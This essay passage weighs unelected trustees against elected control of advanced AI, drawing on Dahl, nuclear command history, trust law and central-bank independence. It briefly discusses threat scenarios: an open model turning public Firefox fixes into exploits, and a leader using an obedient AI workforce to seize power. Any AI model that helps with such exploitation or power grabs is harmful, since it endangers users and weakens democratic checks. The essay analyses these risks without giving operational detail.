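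Some evidence supports his view. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but the updates containing them hadn't yet reached users. An attacker in this position doesn't need a model that can discover the flaw, because the fix shows where it is. So a six-month lead protects people only if they also get the fixes quickly.

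Governments could also limit only a short list of the most dangerous uses. Inspectors could watch large data centres and companies that make DNA to order, which is far less intrusive than watching every computer. Aguirre would use controls built into chips to cap the computing power available to AI, which is practical because so few firms make the chips. He would also restrict the publication of dangerous models, much as governments restrict details of nuclear weapons, and forbid superintelligence for now. But if AI that runs on home computers keeps catching up with the best AI within a year or so, limits on data centres will only delay the spread of a dangerous ability.

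Current rules do almost none of this for open models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but according to The Next Web, it reportedly doesn't cover open ones yet.

Each of these replies requires somebody to decide who gets a model early, how long the public waits and which uses are too dangerous. Whoever decides has some central power, though much less than a ruler. The deciders may only need to hold back a few models for a few months if defences keep up with attacks. If defences fall behind, they will need to watch more and more people, who will need a way to remove the deciders from power.

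## The case for elected control instead of guardians

Elections let people peacefully remove those who make decisions for them. The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl defended elections against guardianship, which he saw as democracy's main rival. Under guardianship, unelected rulers govern everyone else because they claim superior knowledge or virtue.

### Plato's guardians

In the *Republic*, Plato argued that a city would be well governed only when philosophers became kings or kings became philosophers. Dahl found a similar idea in Confucius and in Lenin's claim that the Communist Party had a special right to power because it understood the laws of history.

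Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) has one chapter on guardianship and another criticising it. His *On Democracy* (1998) presents the guardians' case in its most appealing form. A small group tells its fellow citizens that it too believes everyone's good counts equally, but that it knows better than most people how to achieve that good. It asks for exclusive authority and promises to use it for everyone. A board that wanted to hold AI in trust for humanity would say much the same. People already trust doctors with their health and pilots with their lives, and parents decide for young children, so it may seem odd not to trust experts with government.

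Dahl first replies that technical knowledge doesn't settle moral choices. Saving a wilderness may put miners out of work, and spending more on the old may leave less for the young. Evidence helps people see what they would be giving up, but it can't determine how much of one good thing they should sacrifice for another.

He had made the point about nuclear weapons in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile during military rule. Suppose the United States must choose between two strategies. One has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, nearly all Americans die. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of Americans. Scientists can estimate the deaths and generals can guess at the odds, but their expertise doesn't determine which strategy the country should choose.

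People who set the pace of AI make choices like this too. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (2026), Mackenzie Austin quotes Sam Altman as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for people having agency. She objects that nobody elected him to make that choice. He may be right about the trade-off, but running an AI company well doesn't make him an authority on it.

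Dahl also thought experts often misjudge practical matters outside their own speciality. For example, the United States decided to put several nuclear warheads on each of its missiles. Critics relying on little more than common sense warned that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder. Both happened, and by the time of the lecture the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to one warhead per missile.

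Dahl proposed a test for any discipline that claimed to be the science of government. Its members would write policies for a dozen fields, experts in each field would examine them, and everyone else would judge the results. Dahl was sure that no discipline would pass, but a superintelligence might. For AI, his argument therefore has to rest more on the moral choices and on whether anyone can trust the guardian.

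### Finding virtuous rulers

Guardians have to be incorruptible as well as wise, and Dahl said that nobody had found a satisfactory way to identify such people, train them, or dismiss those who turned out badly. If guardians choose their own successors, they may end up choosing relatives instead of talented people. If someone else chooses the guardians, that person needs the same virtue. Dahl expected even good guardians to start abusing their power within a few years or generations.

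Dahl's evidence was the authoritarian regimes of the twentieth century, many of which claimed to be the only true guardians of the common good. Rulers abused their power, and subordinates misled them, as officials misled Khrushchev about meat. A supporter of trusteeship can fairly reply that these regimes mostly took power by force, so they are poor evidence about a board with a charter. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019), a review of his 1989 book, goes further and says nobody has ever put guardianship into practice.

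Another of Dahl's arguments, which depends less on history, compares how democracy and guardianship fail. He called an imperfect democracy a misfortune but an imperfect authoritarian government an abomination. Someone who can't tell which guardians they would get has good reason to choose the system with the milder failures.

The last step in Dahl's case concerns people without power. In 1861 John Stuart Mill asked whether members of the British Parliament ever looked at a question through the eyes of a working man. He thought they saw every question from the employer's side without noticing, though he didn't accuse them of wanting to hurt workers, most of whom couldn't vote. Dahl added that governments had neglected women, slaves and black people in the American South in the same way, and concluded that no group of adults can safely let others rule it.

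The economist Amartya Sen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observed that no independent democracy with a relatively free press had ever had a substantial famine. Herd blames famines under dictators largely on ignorance, and expects an honest AI to end that ignorance. But a democratic government that learns of hunger also has a reason to act, because hungry people can vote against it. An AI could tell a ruler who is secure in power about a famine without giving him that reason to act.

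### Delegation and guardianship

The best reply to Dahl is that democracies already leave important decisions to people whom voters didn't choose. Judges strike down popular laws, central bankers set interest rates, and engineers decide whether a bridge is safe. A board of AI trustees might look like another example. Dahl agreed that governments need experts. He called relying on them while keeping citizens politically equal a serious problem, but said he would have to ignore it in that book.

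Dahl distinguished delegation from guardianship. A patient may follow a doctor's advice and still decide whether to have the operation. Similarly, a democracy can leave lesser decisions to experts, keep the final say on major ones, and take back what it has delegated. Under guardianship, he said, the people give up their authority and can recover it only by revolution.

Austin says FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a body on the same model to coordinate the testing of AI systems before release and the reporting of incidents, but no agency would oversee it. Congress could still overrule it by passing a law, so it wouldn't be a guardian in Dahl's sense, but no elected body would have delegated power to it.

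Courts are a harder case because American federal judges serve for life and voters can't dismiss them. But legislators can rewrite most of the laws that judges apply, and large enough majorities can amend the constitution. This is slow, but it means judges don't have the final say. Independent agencies work under closer controls, such as budgets and judicial review.

With AI, people might keep the legal right to take power back but be unable to use it. A board of trustees running a superintelligence would remain a delegate only while elected bodies, or people who will obey them, held enough of the keys to stop it.

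### The president's briefcase

Nuclear weapons are the closest thing to a test of whether voters can control a technology that could kill most of them, and the results are poor. In 1953 Dahl himself wrote that democratic processes didn't work effectively for atomic energy policy (cited in Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

In his lecture he described the briefcase, nicknamed the Football, that holds the codes an American president would use to order a nuclear attack. The official in charge of it from Lyndon Johnson's presidency to Jimmy Carter's later wrote that each new president had received at most one memo about its contents, among dozens of other memos. As far as the official knew, no president was briefed again, although the contents kept changing. No president could open the case himself. Junior officers, aides and the head of the White House military office had the combination, and if the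 man carrying the case had collapsed on his way to the president, somebody would have had to blow it open.

The elected leader in charge of the United States' nuclear weapons knew little about how to use them. Democratic control was therefore partly a fiction, as a supporter of guardians could argue, but the military specialists who filled the gap didn't do especially well either. As late as 1982, the American centre responsible for warning of an attack had no reliable emergency power supply. Secrecy can also hide harm from the people who suffer it. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, secrecy helped France expose thousands of civilians in Polynesia to radiation from its nuclear tests.

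The problem may lie partly in the weapons themselves. Van Buuren concludes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that some nuclear strategies are more compatible with democracy than others, but that none is compatible enough. Unlike decisions to use nuclear weapons, most decisions about advanced AI don't have to be made within minutes of a warning. Legislators have time to debate what companies may train and release, provided they know what the companies are doing.

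### Laws, licences and public ownership

Elected control of AI would mostly mean legislation. A legislature could forbid some systems and require a licence for others. A developer might need one licence before a very large training run and another before releasing the model, and would lose them if it broke the conditions. Voters would choose the legislators who set the standard, so they wouldn't have to understand each model themselves. The legislators could change the standard or replace the people who applied it.

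American proposals range from a ban on superintelligence to a compulsory "kill switch" for dangerous systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei told CBS that a kill switch could be a good idea. He opposed a ban, arguing that it would mean giving up medical cures and that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway. Under elected control, he could make these arguments to a legislature, which could reject them.

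The agency that issued the licences would need people who understood the technology, and most of them work for the companies. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites a Stanford finding that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa point out that voters can remove governments and challenge laws but have almost no influence inside AI companies. They also note that governments increasingly work through software these companies built. A ministry may hesitate to withdraw a licence from the firm that runs its computers.

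Public ownership could reduce that dependence. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) urge governments to support an alternative to corporate AI. They admit that public bodies can become corrupt too, but say voters can at least control them through elections. A public model wouldn't have to be the best in the world to be useful, since it would give the government something to switch to and staff who knew how such systems worked.

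An opinion piece in IPS Journal also calls for public alternatives, but it reports that many people believe electoral democracies have in effect become oligarchies. If they are right, a public AI company might serve the same wealthy people as a private one. So elected control also depends on rules that aren't about AI, such as limits on campaign donations.

### Citizens' assemblies and public input

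A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually picked by lot, who hear from experts, discuss a question for several days or weekends and make recommendations. Its members have no donors to please and more time to learn than most voters. The political theorist Hélène Landemore is a prominent designer of such assemblies. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she argues for involving the public in decisions that technology leaders keep saying "we" must make.

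Voters can't remove the members of an assembly picked by lottery, so an assembly with the final say would be a guardian. This is less of a problem if the assembly advises a legislature that must answer its recommendations in public. Local governments can try the idea on a small scale first. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* mentions more than 150 documented examples of local AI governance worldwide, some of which let residents help decide how public services use AI.

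AI companies have consulted the public too. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) complains that a small group inside each company decides how its AI should behave, and suggests letting users help write the rules. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, tried something like this by bringing together about 1,000 Americans to revise the written principles, or "constitution", that guide Claude. The newsletter Obsolete calls this little more than market research, because the company decides whether and how to use the answers. It also objects that companies ask people how to adjust the technology, but never whether anyone should build it.

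Amodei has said that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, though he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are so slow. He has a point about their speed, but if the company decides when the public is quick enough to be consulted, the company is still in control.

Public input can improve a company's rules, but it isn't control, because the company still decides when the two sides disagree. Daly suggests a useful standard for schools and public agencies that buy AI. Before signing, they should publish a plain account of what data the system needs and who can suspend it, give people time to question the terms, and then explain which objections changed the contract. An AI company could promise to do the same with an assembly's recommendations. This would become control only if a law let someone outside the company overrule its decisions.

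### What Americans tell pollsters

Austin says any system for governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable. Anthropic's exercise was partly representative, since it consulted 1,000 members of the public, all of them American. But they had no way to penalise the company if it ignored them.

Austin cites two recent polls to show that the public wants something better. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be introduced. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

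She gives these figures without the sample sizes or the full questions, and the wording could matter a great deal. Dahl's lecture describes an experiment about a flu outbreak that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. Most people preferred a plan that would save 200 for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. But when the researchers described the same two plans in terms of deaths instead of lives saved, most people chose the gamble, and experts were no more consistent than anyone else.

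The Wall Street Journal's figures similarly imply that at least 6 per cent of those polled want a pause but not immediate federal regulation, although it is hard to see who except a government could impose a pause. The reported questions also don't ask people to choose between elected politicians and trustees, and the 86 per cent who want "independent" standards might be happy for unelected experts to write them. The polls are good evidence that Americans want somebody to restrain the companies, but they reveal little about who Americans think should do it.

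An elected government may be able to ignore its voters for some time. Before the companies' leaders signed a voluntary accord in September, President Trump threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI down. Voters can punish him or his party at the next election, but they will also be voting on the economy, immigration and other issues.

### Several elected governments together

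When CBS asked Amodei whether he would give the technology up to the government, he answered, "To the right combination of governments." Asked again whether he would hand over the company, he said he didn't know about that, but proposed "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments. He expected this to take years. Obsolete points out that he also thinks AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year, so the oversight might come long after the AI does.

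Amodei didn't say how it would work. One possibility is a council with a delegate from each country. Several delegates would have to agree before any company could run a system above a certain level of capability, and each parliament could recall its own delegate. No single president could then direct the technology, at least legally, and the council would exercise delegated power rather than rule as a guardian.

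But voters would be far from the decisions. A French voter who disliked something the council did could help elect a new government, which might send a new delegate, who would have to persuade the others. The philosopher Francis Cheneval proposes going further with nuclear weapons by giving a supranational authority sole power over their storage, research and testing, though he acknowledges in *Nuclear Weapons Under Supranational Authority* (2024) that this would bring new risks. Amodei sees the nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a possible model for limiting the speed of AI development, but he has little hope because the military advantage of pulling ahead is so large.

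### People without a vote

The hardest problem for elected control is that only a country's living adults can vote in its elections, whereas AI may affect everybody for a very long time. Dahl thought a democracy should include nearly all adults subject to its laws. That leaves out the girl in Azerbaijan, who isn't subject to American law, even if an American decision about AI could kill her. But his reason for including people applies to her too, because a government she can't vote for will probably neglect her interests. So Dahl's argument against guardians also counts against letting American voters decide for the world.

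Joint oversight would help only partly. Americans make up about 4 per cent of humanity, and by Hadshar's figures, a council of every electoral democracy would answer to about a quarter. A worldwide citizens' assembly could include the rest. If it had 1,000 members chosen by lot, Azerbaijan, with about ten million people, could expect roughly one seat. That member could speak for the girl but would have no power to make a government listen.

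Defenders of elected control can reply that trustees wouldn't necessarily treat her better. A charter might require them to consider her interests, but she would still need a court or a government able to enforce it. Elected governments can at least sign treaties that give foreigners a right to be heard or compensated. Her own government can also bargain for her, though it may have little to offer.

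People who haven't been born can't vote, but a democracy can leave its decisions open so that they can repeal laws they dislike when they grow up. This fits the duty Brown Weiss describes to preserve options for later generations. However, it doesn't help with irreversible decisions, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

A legislature could make such decisions harder to take. Sweden's parliament, for example, normally has to pass a constitutional change twice, with an election in between. The same rule for irreversible steps in AI would give voters a chance to object, including some who were too young to vote in the previous election. But it could delay a decision for years, which is a serious drawback if a rival country is moving faster.

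### If the elected leader is the danger

Elected control gives politicians legal authority over AI, but in nonplus's estimates most of the risk comes from scenarios that involve a head of government. A president who could command both the AI companies and the army would be better placed to seize power than any chief executive.

Dahl would say that an elected leader is only part of a democracy. His list of what a large democracy needs also includes free and frequent elections, freedom of expression, independent sources of information, the right to form parties and other groups, and citizenship for all permanent residents. A president who used AI to control the news or track the opposition could destroy most of these and still hold elections. A law that gives "the government" control of AI therefore has to specify which branch or agency gets which powers. The legislature could write the rules,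 a regulator that the president can't dismiss at will could apply them, and courts could hear complaints, with none of the three holding the model weights.

Austin's account of recent events shows how far the United States is from this. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies, now also sits on the president's new task force for managing the government's relationship with those companies.

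Voters and protesters can sometimes remove a leader who has weakened these checks. According to the IPS Journal piece, a student-led opposition recently ended Aleksandar Vučić's 14 years in power in Serbia. But Vučić depended on human police and officials, and a leader with an obedient AI workforce might not need them.

Putting trustees in charge wouldn't remove the danger either. A board needs somewhere to meet and keep its computers, and it relies on the local police to protect both places. A president willing to defy a legislature and the courts could probably send soldiers to a data centre, whoever owned it. An independent board might slow him down, and so might foreign governments that shared in the oversight, especially if some of the computers were in their countries. A fixed term helps too, because a leader who wants to stay in power has only until the next election to replace the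 people who could refuse his orders, or to persuade enough of them to help him cancel it.

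## How unelected trustees could be held to account

Voters can't remove unelected trustees, but there are other ways to hold powerful people to account. Judges can fine bankers, and donors can stop giving to a charity that wastes their money. Similar tools might restrain a small board that controlled advanced AI.

### Who has the right to an answer

People who call an organisation unaccountable often disagree about whom it should answer to. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe two models of accountability. In the delegation model, powerful people answer to whoever gave them their power. In the participation model, they answer to everyone their decisions affect.

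In a national election, the people who grant power are much the same as the people who live with the results. The two groups are very different for a body like the World Bank. It lends to poor countries, but governments give it its powers and much of its money, and the rich ones hold the most votes. Grant and Keohane say that senior officials who badly antagonise the American government, such as the Bank's former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, have to resign. The delegation model treats this as accountability working as it should, although people harmed by the Bank's projects, such as a farmer whose land is flooded by a dam it paid for, would probably disagree.

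Participation is harder to organise. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected by a decision were enough to give people a right to take part in it, anyone who buys petrol could join the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. AI may affect everyone alive, but there is no world electorate to represent them. In surveys of 70 countries in the 1990s, only 15 per cent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world.

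A problem with delegation is that the founders may have had no right to speak for humanity. If a billionaire sets up a trust and appoints his friends as trustees, they can be fully accountable to him and still have no enforceable duty to a girl in Azerbaijan.

A trustee, unlike a delegate, can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within her powers and served the purpose of her office. Her overseers can test that defence only if the purpose is precise, because she could justify almost any decision as serving "the benefit of humanity".

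Officials can also be held to account after they act. Impeachment punishes an official for something already done, whereas a president's veto stops a bill before it becomes law. Fear of punishment can prevent an abuse, but only if the would-be abuser expects that others will still be able to punish him afterwards.

### A secret deal

Suppose forty governments create and fund a trust to hold the world's most capable AI, and their council appoints nine trustees. The charter requires the trustees to offer the system to every member country on the same terms. Five trustees come to believe that one government would keep the peace if it had a decisive advantage. They outvote the other four and secretly give that government exclusive use of a much stronger version. The other member countries keep using the old version and don't know the new one exists.

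Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability, and each gives somebody a chance to catch the five trustees.

Hierarchical accountability is a boss's power over staff. If trustees secretly misused the organisation's computers, an engineer would probably find out first, because thousands of chips would be busy with unscheduled work. She could complain to her manager, who would report it to the trustees. They have no boss inside the organisation, so her career would be most at risk.

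The council of governments provides supervisory accountability, in which one organisation oversees another. It wouldn't learn of the deal from the trustees' reports, so it would need inspectors who could examine the machines. It could then cancel the deal and dismiss the five trustees. But the favoured government has a seat on the council. If dismissal requires a unanimous vote, that government can block it, and if it requires a majority, the government can offer wavering members a share of the new system.

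The same governments can also hold the trustees to account financially, because they fund the trust. Their auditors might notice a far too large electricity bill, and the governments could refuse to fund the next year's budget. Parliament gained much of its power in seventeenth-century England this way, because kings needed its taxes. A trust that earned its own income by selling AI services would depend less on its funders, and if the trustees favoured one government, that government would willingly cover any shortfall.

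Legal accountability carries the heaviest penalties of the seven kinds. A court could annul the deal, remove the trustees from office and order them to hand over documents. If they had committed a crime, they could go to prison. But somebody has to suspect enough to bring a case, and judges would consider only whether the trustees had broken the law or the charter, so loose wording in the charter might protect them.

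Market accountability depends on customers and investors. Drug companies that pay for an old version of the trust's AI might wonder why competitors in one country had suddenly become much better at designing medicines. They could take their business elsewhere, and banks could charge the trust more for loans. This would hurt a firm whose rivals sold something just as good, but few customers would be able to boycott the best AI in the world.

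Peer accountability comes from similar organisations, such as other AI developers and safety institutes. They might notice that the trust had stopped sharing test results, and could refuse to work with it until it explained why. Peers can correct one another when they can examine the evidence. In 1995 Greenpeace claimed that a Shell oil installation, the Brent Spar, contained 5,000 tons of oil, and an independent marine body later broadly confirmed Shell's much lower estimate. If the trust let no outsiders examine its machines, its peers could only guess whether its claims were true.

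If the engineer went to a newspaper, anyone in the world could object. The penalty would be damage to the trustees' reputations, which matters a good deal to people who joined the board for the honour. The favoured government might not care. Grant and Keohane give the example of 2003, when France, Germany and Russia tried to restrain the United States by denying that its attack on Iraq was legitimate.

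The seven mechanisms offer less protection than they seem to, because nearly all of them depend on the same few people talking. If each had an independent one-in-five chance of exposing the deal (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 79 per cent. Because they are not independent, the real chance might be little better than one in five. A charter that protected the engineer's job and let inspectors arrive unannounced would help every mechanism.

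Grant and Keohane thought information was the easiest part of accountability to provide and penalties were the hardest. They were writing about bodies such as the World Bank, whose dams anyone can see, but when an AI system is secret, both information and penalties are hard to provide.

More pressure on trustees can also make their decisions worse. Grant and Keohane expected that fierce criticism of the World Bank's big dams would make it reluctant to build even the good ones. Stephenson and Gersen (2023) describe in *Over-Accountability* how overseers who reason well but know too little can reward bad decisions. For example, one board might release a risky model and get lucky, while another holds a model back and prevents a disaster without anyone knowing. A council that judged by visible results would praise the first board, which would encourage future trustees to take similar risks.

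### Who may sue when everyone is a beneficiary?

A villager can take the baker to court because the village is small and its inhabitants are easy to identify. American courts are much less willing to hear claims from beneficiaries of a trust that serves the public.

Mary Katherine Axtell, who died in Missouri by 1960, left a farm to be turned into a ranch where children could stay and learn about farming. She also left money for the higher education of "capable children" in two counties. Decades later, some local families sued the trust company in charge. They said it had never opened the ranch or paid for anyone's education, and they claimed to represent at least 6,000 people. The state's supreme court ordered the lower court to dismiss their claims, and did not decide whether the accusations were true.

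Judge Price (2003) explained in *State ex rel. Nixon v. Hutcherson* that the families might have benefited from the trust, but none of them was certain to. If every possible beneficiary could sue, trustees might spend all their time and money in court. The law therefore leaves such cases to the state's attorney general, though someone with a "special interest", such as a member of a small, identifiable group, can also sue. An interest that everybody shares isn't special, so this rule would prevent almost every beneficiary of a trust for humanity from suing.

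Attorneys general oversee charities for historical reasons. In the English tradition, the attorney general acts for the Crown as *parens patriae*, roughly the parent of the country, and represents the interests a charity serves, according to *The Attorney General's Role in Relation to Charities*. New York made this a duty by statute, according to New York Appellate Digest.

State charity regulators may not have enough staff to hold trustees to account. Tierney (2016), in *More Resources Needed for State Charities Oversight*, reports that more than half of the American jurisdictions that replied to a survey had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time employees overseeing charities, including investigators and accountants. An office that small could hardly supervise a trust with the world's most capable AI.

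An attorney general also works for one government. In the secret deal, that could be the government that received the AI. No official has the job of suing on behalf of humanity.

People other than the attorney general can sometimes sue over a charitable trust. A donor's heir and some alumni and students sued Yale University over one after Connecticut's attorney general chose not to take part, but the trial court dismissed the case because they lacked standing (the right to sue), according to the extract in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*. Trustees have a stronger claim to standing. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a California case in which a minority of trustees sued the majority, the court noted that most other jurisdictions don't reserve such suits for the attorney general. The four outvoted trustees in the secret deal would therefore be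 well placed to sue, especially since they already know what happened.

Donors can sometimes sue too. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the judge ruled that he could try to enforce conditions on the $38 million he had donated, even though he had given it through an intermediary. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the judge thought the opposite rule would leave many charitable trusts without enforcement. Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* notes that the verdict didn't decide whether his complaint was right. Musk also runs a competing AI company, and the public can't count on a rich rival to defend its interests.

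The founders of a new trust could avoid some of these problems by writing the right to sue into its charter. They might give that right to every member government, each trustee and an independent public advocate, who would choose the strongest complaints from everyone else. They would also have to name a court and make sure its judges could see secret documents.

### Acting for those who cannot

A public advocate would be an example of what the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein calls surrogate accountability. *Accountability in an Unequal World* (Rubenstein, 2007) addresses the problem that weak people can't penalise powerful ones. Since inequality is unlikely to disappear soon, Rubenstein looks for a second-best arrangement in which someone stronger acts for the weak, for instance by investigating the powerful or imposing the penalty.

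A human rights group in Paris could hold the trustees to account on behalf of the girl in Azerbaijan. It could hire lawyers, read the trust's financial records and persuade the French government to threaten the trust's funding. She would get some protection that she could not have arranged herself.

But she didn't choose the group and can't dismiss it. It may misunderstand what she wants, or prefer cases that attract donors. Grant and Keohane note that few campaigning organisations answer to anyone except their members and funders. Rubenstein thinks surrogate accountability is usually worse than the ordinary kind, though it has some advantages. It makes most sense where there would otherwise be no accountability.

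People who haven't been born can't choose who represents them, so several countries have appointed someone to do it. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't overrule them. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 but never replaced him after his term ended in 2006, and future people couldn't object. A representative whose work may inconvenience powerful people needs a budget and a term of office that those people can't cut.

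Courts can also help hold trustees to account. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to sue over logging licences on behalf of their own generation and those still to come. In such a case, judges can stop irreversible damage without knowing much about what people in 2300 will want. They would find it harder to assess a claim by trustees that future people would be grateful for a risk the trustees took.

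### What central banks show

Central bankers are the best-known modern example of powerful unelected officials. They can raise the cost of mortgages, and voters can't remove them. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has tried to work out when such power is legitimate.

What economists call credible commitment is a stronger reason for central bankers to have power than their expertise. A government that promises low inflation will be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, and if businesses expect this, they raise their prices in advance. A central banker who never stands for election, and whose reputation depends on keeping prices stable, can make a promise that people believe. Expertise is the reason many people would give, but Tucker, in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, thinks it isn't enough, since experts could publish their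 advice and leave the decision to politicians.

Politicians find it hard to keep many promises, so Tucker adds further conditions. In the slides for a 2018 lecture on his book, *Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018), he sets out when a legislature should give power to an independent agency and how it should design one. His main conditions would allow AI trustees some jobs and rule out others:

| Tucker's condition | Blocking models that fail an agreed safety test | Running a superintelligence for everyone's benefit |
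|---|---|---|
| The public broadly agrees on the purpose | Probably, if the test is about weapons of mass destruction | No |
| Politicians would find it hard to keep the promise themselves | Yes, since a minister may want a popular launch before an election | Yes |
| The job involves no big choices about basic values or who gets what | Mostly | No, because it would consist largely of such choices |
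| Outsiders can check whether the agency is meeting its objective | Yes, if inspectors can repeat the test | Hardly |

Tucker also wants an agency's decisions to come from a committee whose members each have one vote, because open disagreement shows the public what is at stake. The agency should publish the principles it will follow and reveal enough for the elected assembly to decide whether to keep, change or abolish the arrangement. He criticises bank supervision as a "trust us" regime, because supervisors insist they can't publish what they know about a bank, and nobody can judge their work until the bank fails. Trustees who kept an AI's abilities secret for safety reasons would be asking for the same trust.

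Sometimes the reason for delegating power disappears. In 2017 the economist Larry Summers told Tucker that central banks had become independent to fight high inflation, and that their independence needed rethinking now that inflation was too low. Tucker replied that politicians would still have struggled to stimulate the economy after the 2008 crisis, because low interest rates annoy savers, who tend to vote. Circumstances are likely to change faster in AI than in banking, so legislators would have to review the trustees' powers more often.

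All this assumes an elected legislature that can set the objective and take the power back. A national AI agency would have one, but a world trust would not unless the member countries' parliaments could act together, and some member countries have no freely elected parliament.

### Overseeing people who know more than you do

Even a determined legislature may not understand what the trustees are doing. Administrative law, which governs public agencies, has long dealt with this problem. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws five lessons from American administrative law for handing regulatory work to AI systems. Most of them apply to human trustees too.

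It is often sensible to rely on people who know more. Overseers can correct experts without taking over their work, but too much interference wastes the experts' knowledge, and too little lets them pursue their own aims.

Caputo also recommends delegating only specific, limited tasks. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a very important question. He suggests people might keep some decisions for themselves, such as which risks are too serious to accept.

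A judge can also check how an agency made its decision without knowing whether the decision was right. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against an agency that had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency thought the seat belts might not work well, but gave no reason for not requiring airbags instead. The judges could see that gap without being engineers. If AI trustees had to record the evidence and reasons for every grant of access, the five in the secret deal would have had to write a false explanation or none at all.

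Agencies usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. People affected by a rule often know things the experts don't, and this lets them object before it takes effect.

A clever official can invent good reasons for a bad decision. Caputo thinks this might be easier to detect in an AI, because researchers can monitor its written reasoning and examine its inner workings. Current methods for doing this are imperfect. He also calls his analysis preliminary and warns that administrative law doesn't fit many of the problems of governing AI.

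Trustees who follow good procedures may still lack the right to decide. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that power must serve the right ends, follow the right procedures and be held by the right people. In *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024), he discusses the system Apple and Google designed to let phones warn people of contact with someone who had COVID-19. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but gave less help to human contact tracers. Lazar argues that health authorities in democracies should have made that choice, even if the companies struck the right balance. By the same standard, a board could publish excellent reasons for its decisions and still lack the right to make them for the world.

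Judges also need proof that trustees broke a rule, whereas voters can dismiss a government because they are tired of it. Ferejohn (2007), in *Accountability in a Global Context*, thinks legal and deliberative mechanisms can't wholly replace this arbitrary power. The power matters most when trustees follow every rule but still make people miserable. A founder could similarly let the council dismiss trustees without giving a reason, but the trustees might then become too afraid of the council to use their own judgment.

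### Terms and expiry dates

Term limits can restrain trustees without anyone having to prove that they did something wrong. Governors of the American Federal Reserve can't be reappointed after serving a full 14-year term, so they have less reason to please whoever makes the appointments. But 14 years is a very long time in AI. Trustees with two-year terms would have less time to build up personal power, but they would spend much of that time learning the job and looking for their next one.

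An expiry clause ends the institution's power as well as the individual's. Tucker observes that American laws are hard to pass and then hard to repeal. With an expiry clause, trustees lose their power unless enough lawmakers vote to renew it, so a deadlock ends that power instead of preserving it. Congress gave the first two national banks twenty-year charters, and both lapsed.

Disposing of an AI is harder than closing a bank, because somebody still has the model weights when the trust expires. The charter therefore has to specify who receives or destroys them. If hospitals and power stations depend on the system by then, the council may renew the trust every time because it has no safe way to end it. The founders could require the trustees to rehearse a shutdown or handover every year, so that the council could safely decline to renew.

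Some people would rather end the trust when humanity is ready than on a fixed date, but then the trustees would judge when that was. Immanuel Kant complained in 1784 that guardians first make their wards as docile as cattle, then warn them how dangerous it would be to walk alone. AI trustees could do this without bad intentions, because if they made all the difficult decisions for thirty years, other people really would be out of practice.

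Trusts for children often end at a set age, so the trustees don't decide when to give up control. English law also lets adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all of the property end a trust early if they all agree, even if the trustees object. Humanity could never use this rule, because eight billion people won't all agree and those who haven't been born can't consent.

A fixed date has risks too, since it might arrive in the middle of a war. A reasonable compromise would let the trustees ask for short extensions, each of which an outside body would have to approve by a larger majority than the last. The trustees would then have to convince others that the world wasn't ready. Tucker similarly suggests letting elected politicians temporarily extend an agency's powers in an emergency.

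### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, then think carefully about what kind of future it wants. He called this second stage the "long reflection". People would carry on with ordinary life but put off irreversible choices until they had discussed them at length.

The idea appeals to supporters of trusteeship because it gives the trustees a modest job. They would keep options open, as Brown Weiss wanted, and let others choose among them. Herd's secure ruler would also have centuries to think, but he would think alone and could act on his conclusions whenever he liked.

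Deciding what counts as irreversible would be hard. Launching self-copying spacecraft would be irreversible, and so would giving one group permanent control. But waiting is also irreversible for someone who dies of a disease that AI could have cured, so the pause would have to allow medicine and other benefits that don't commit later generations to anything.

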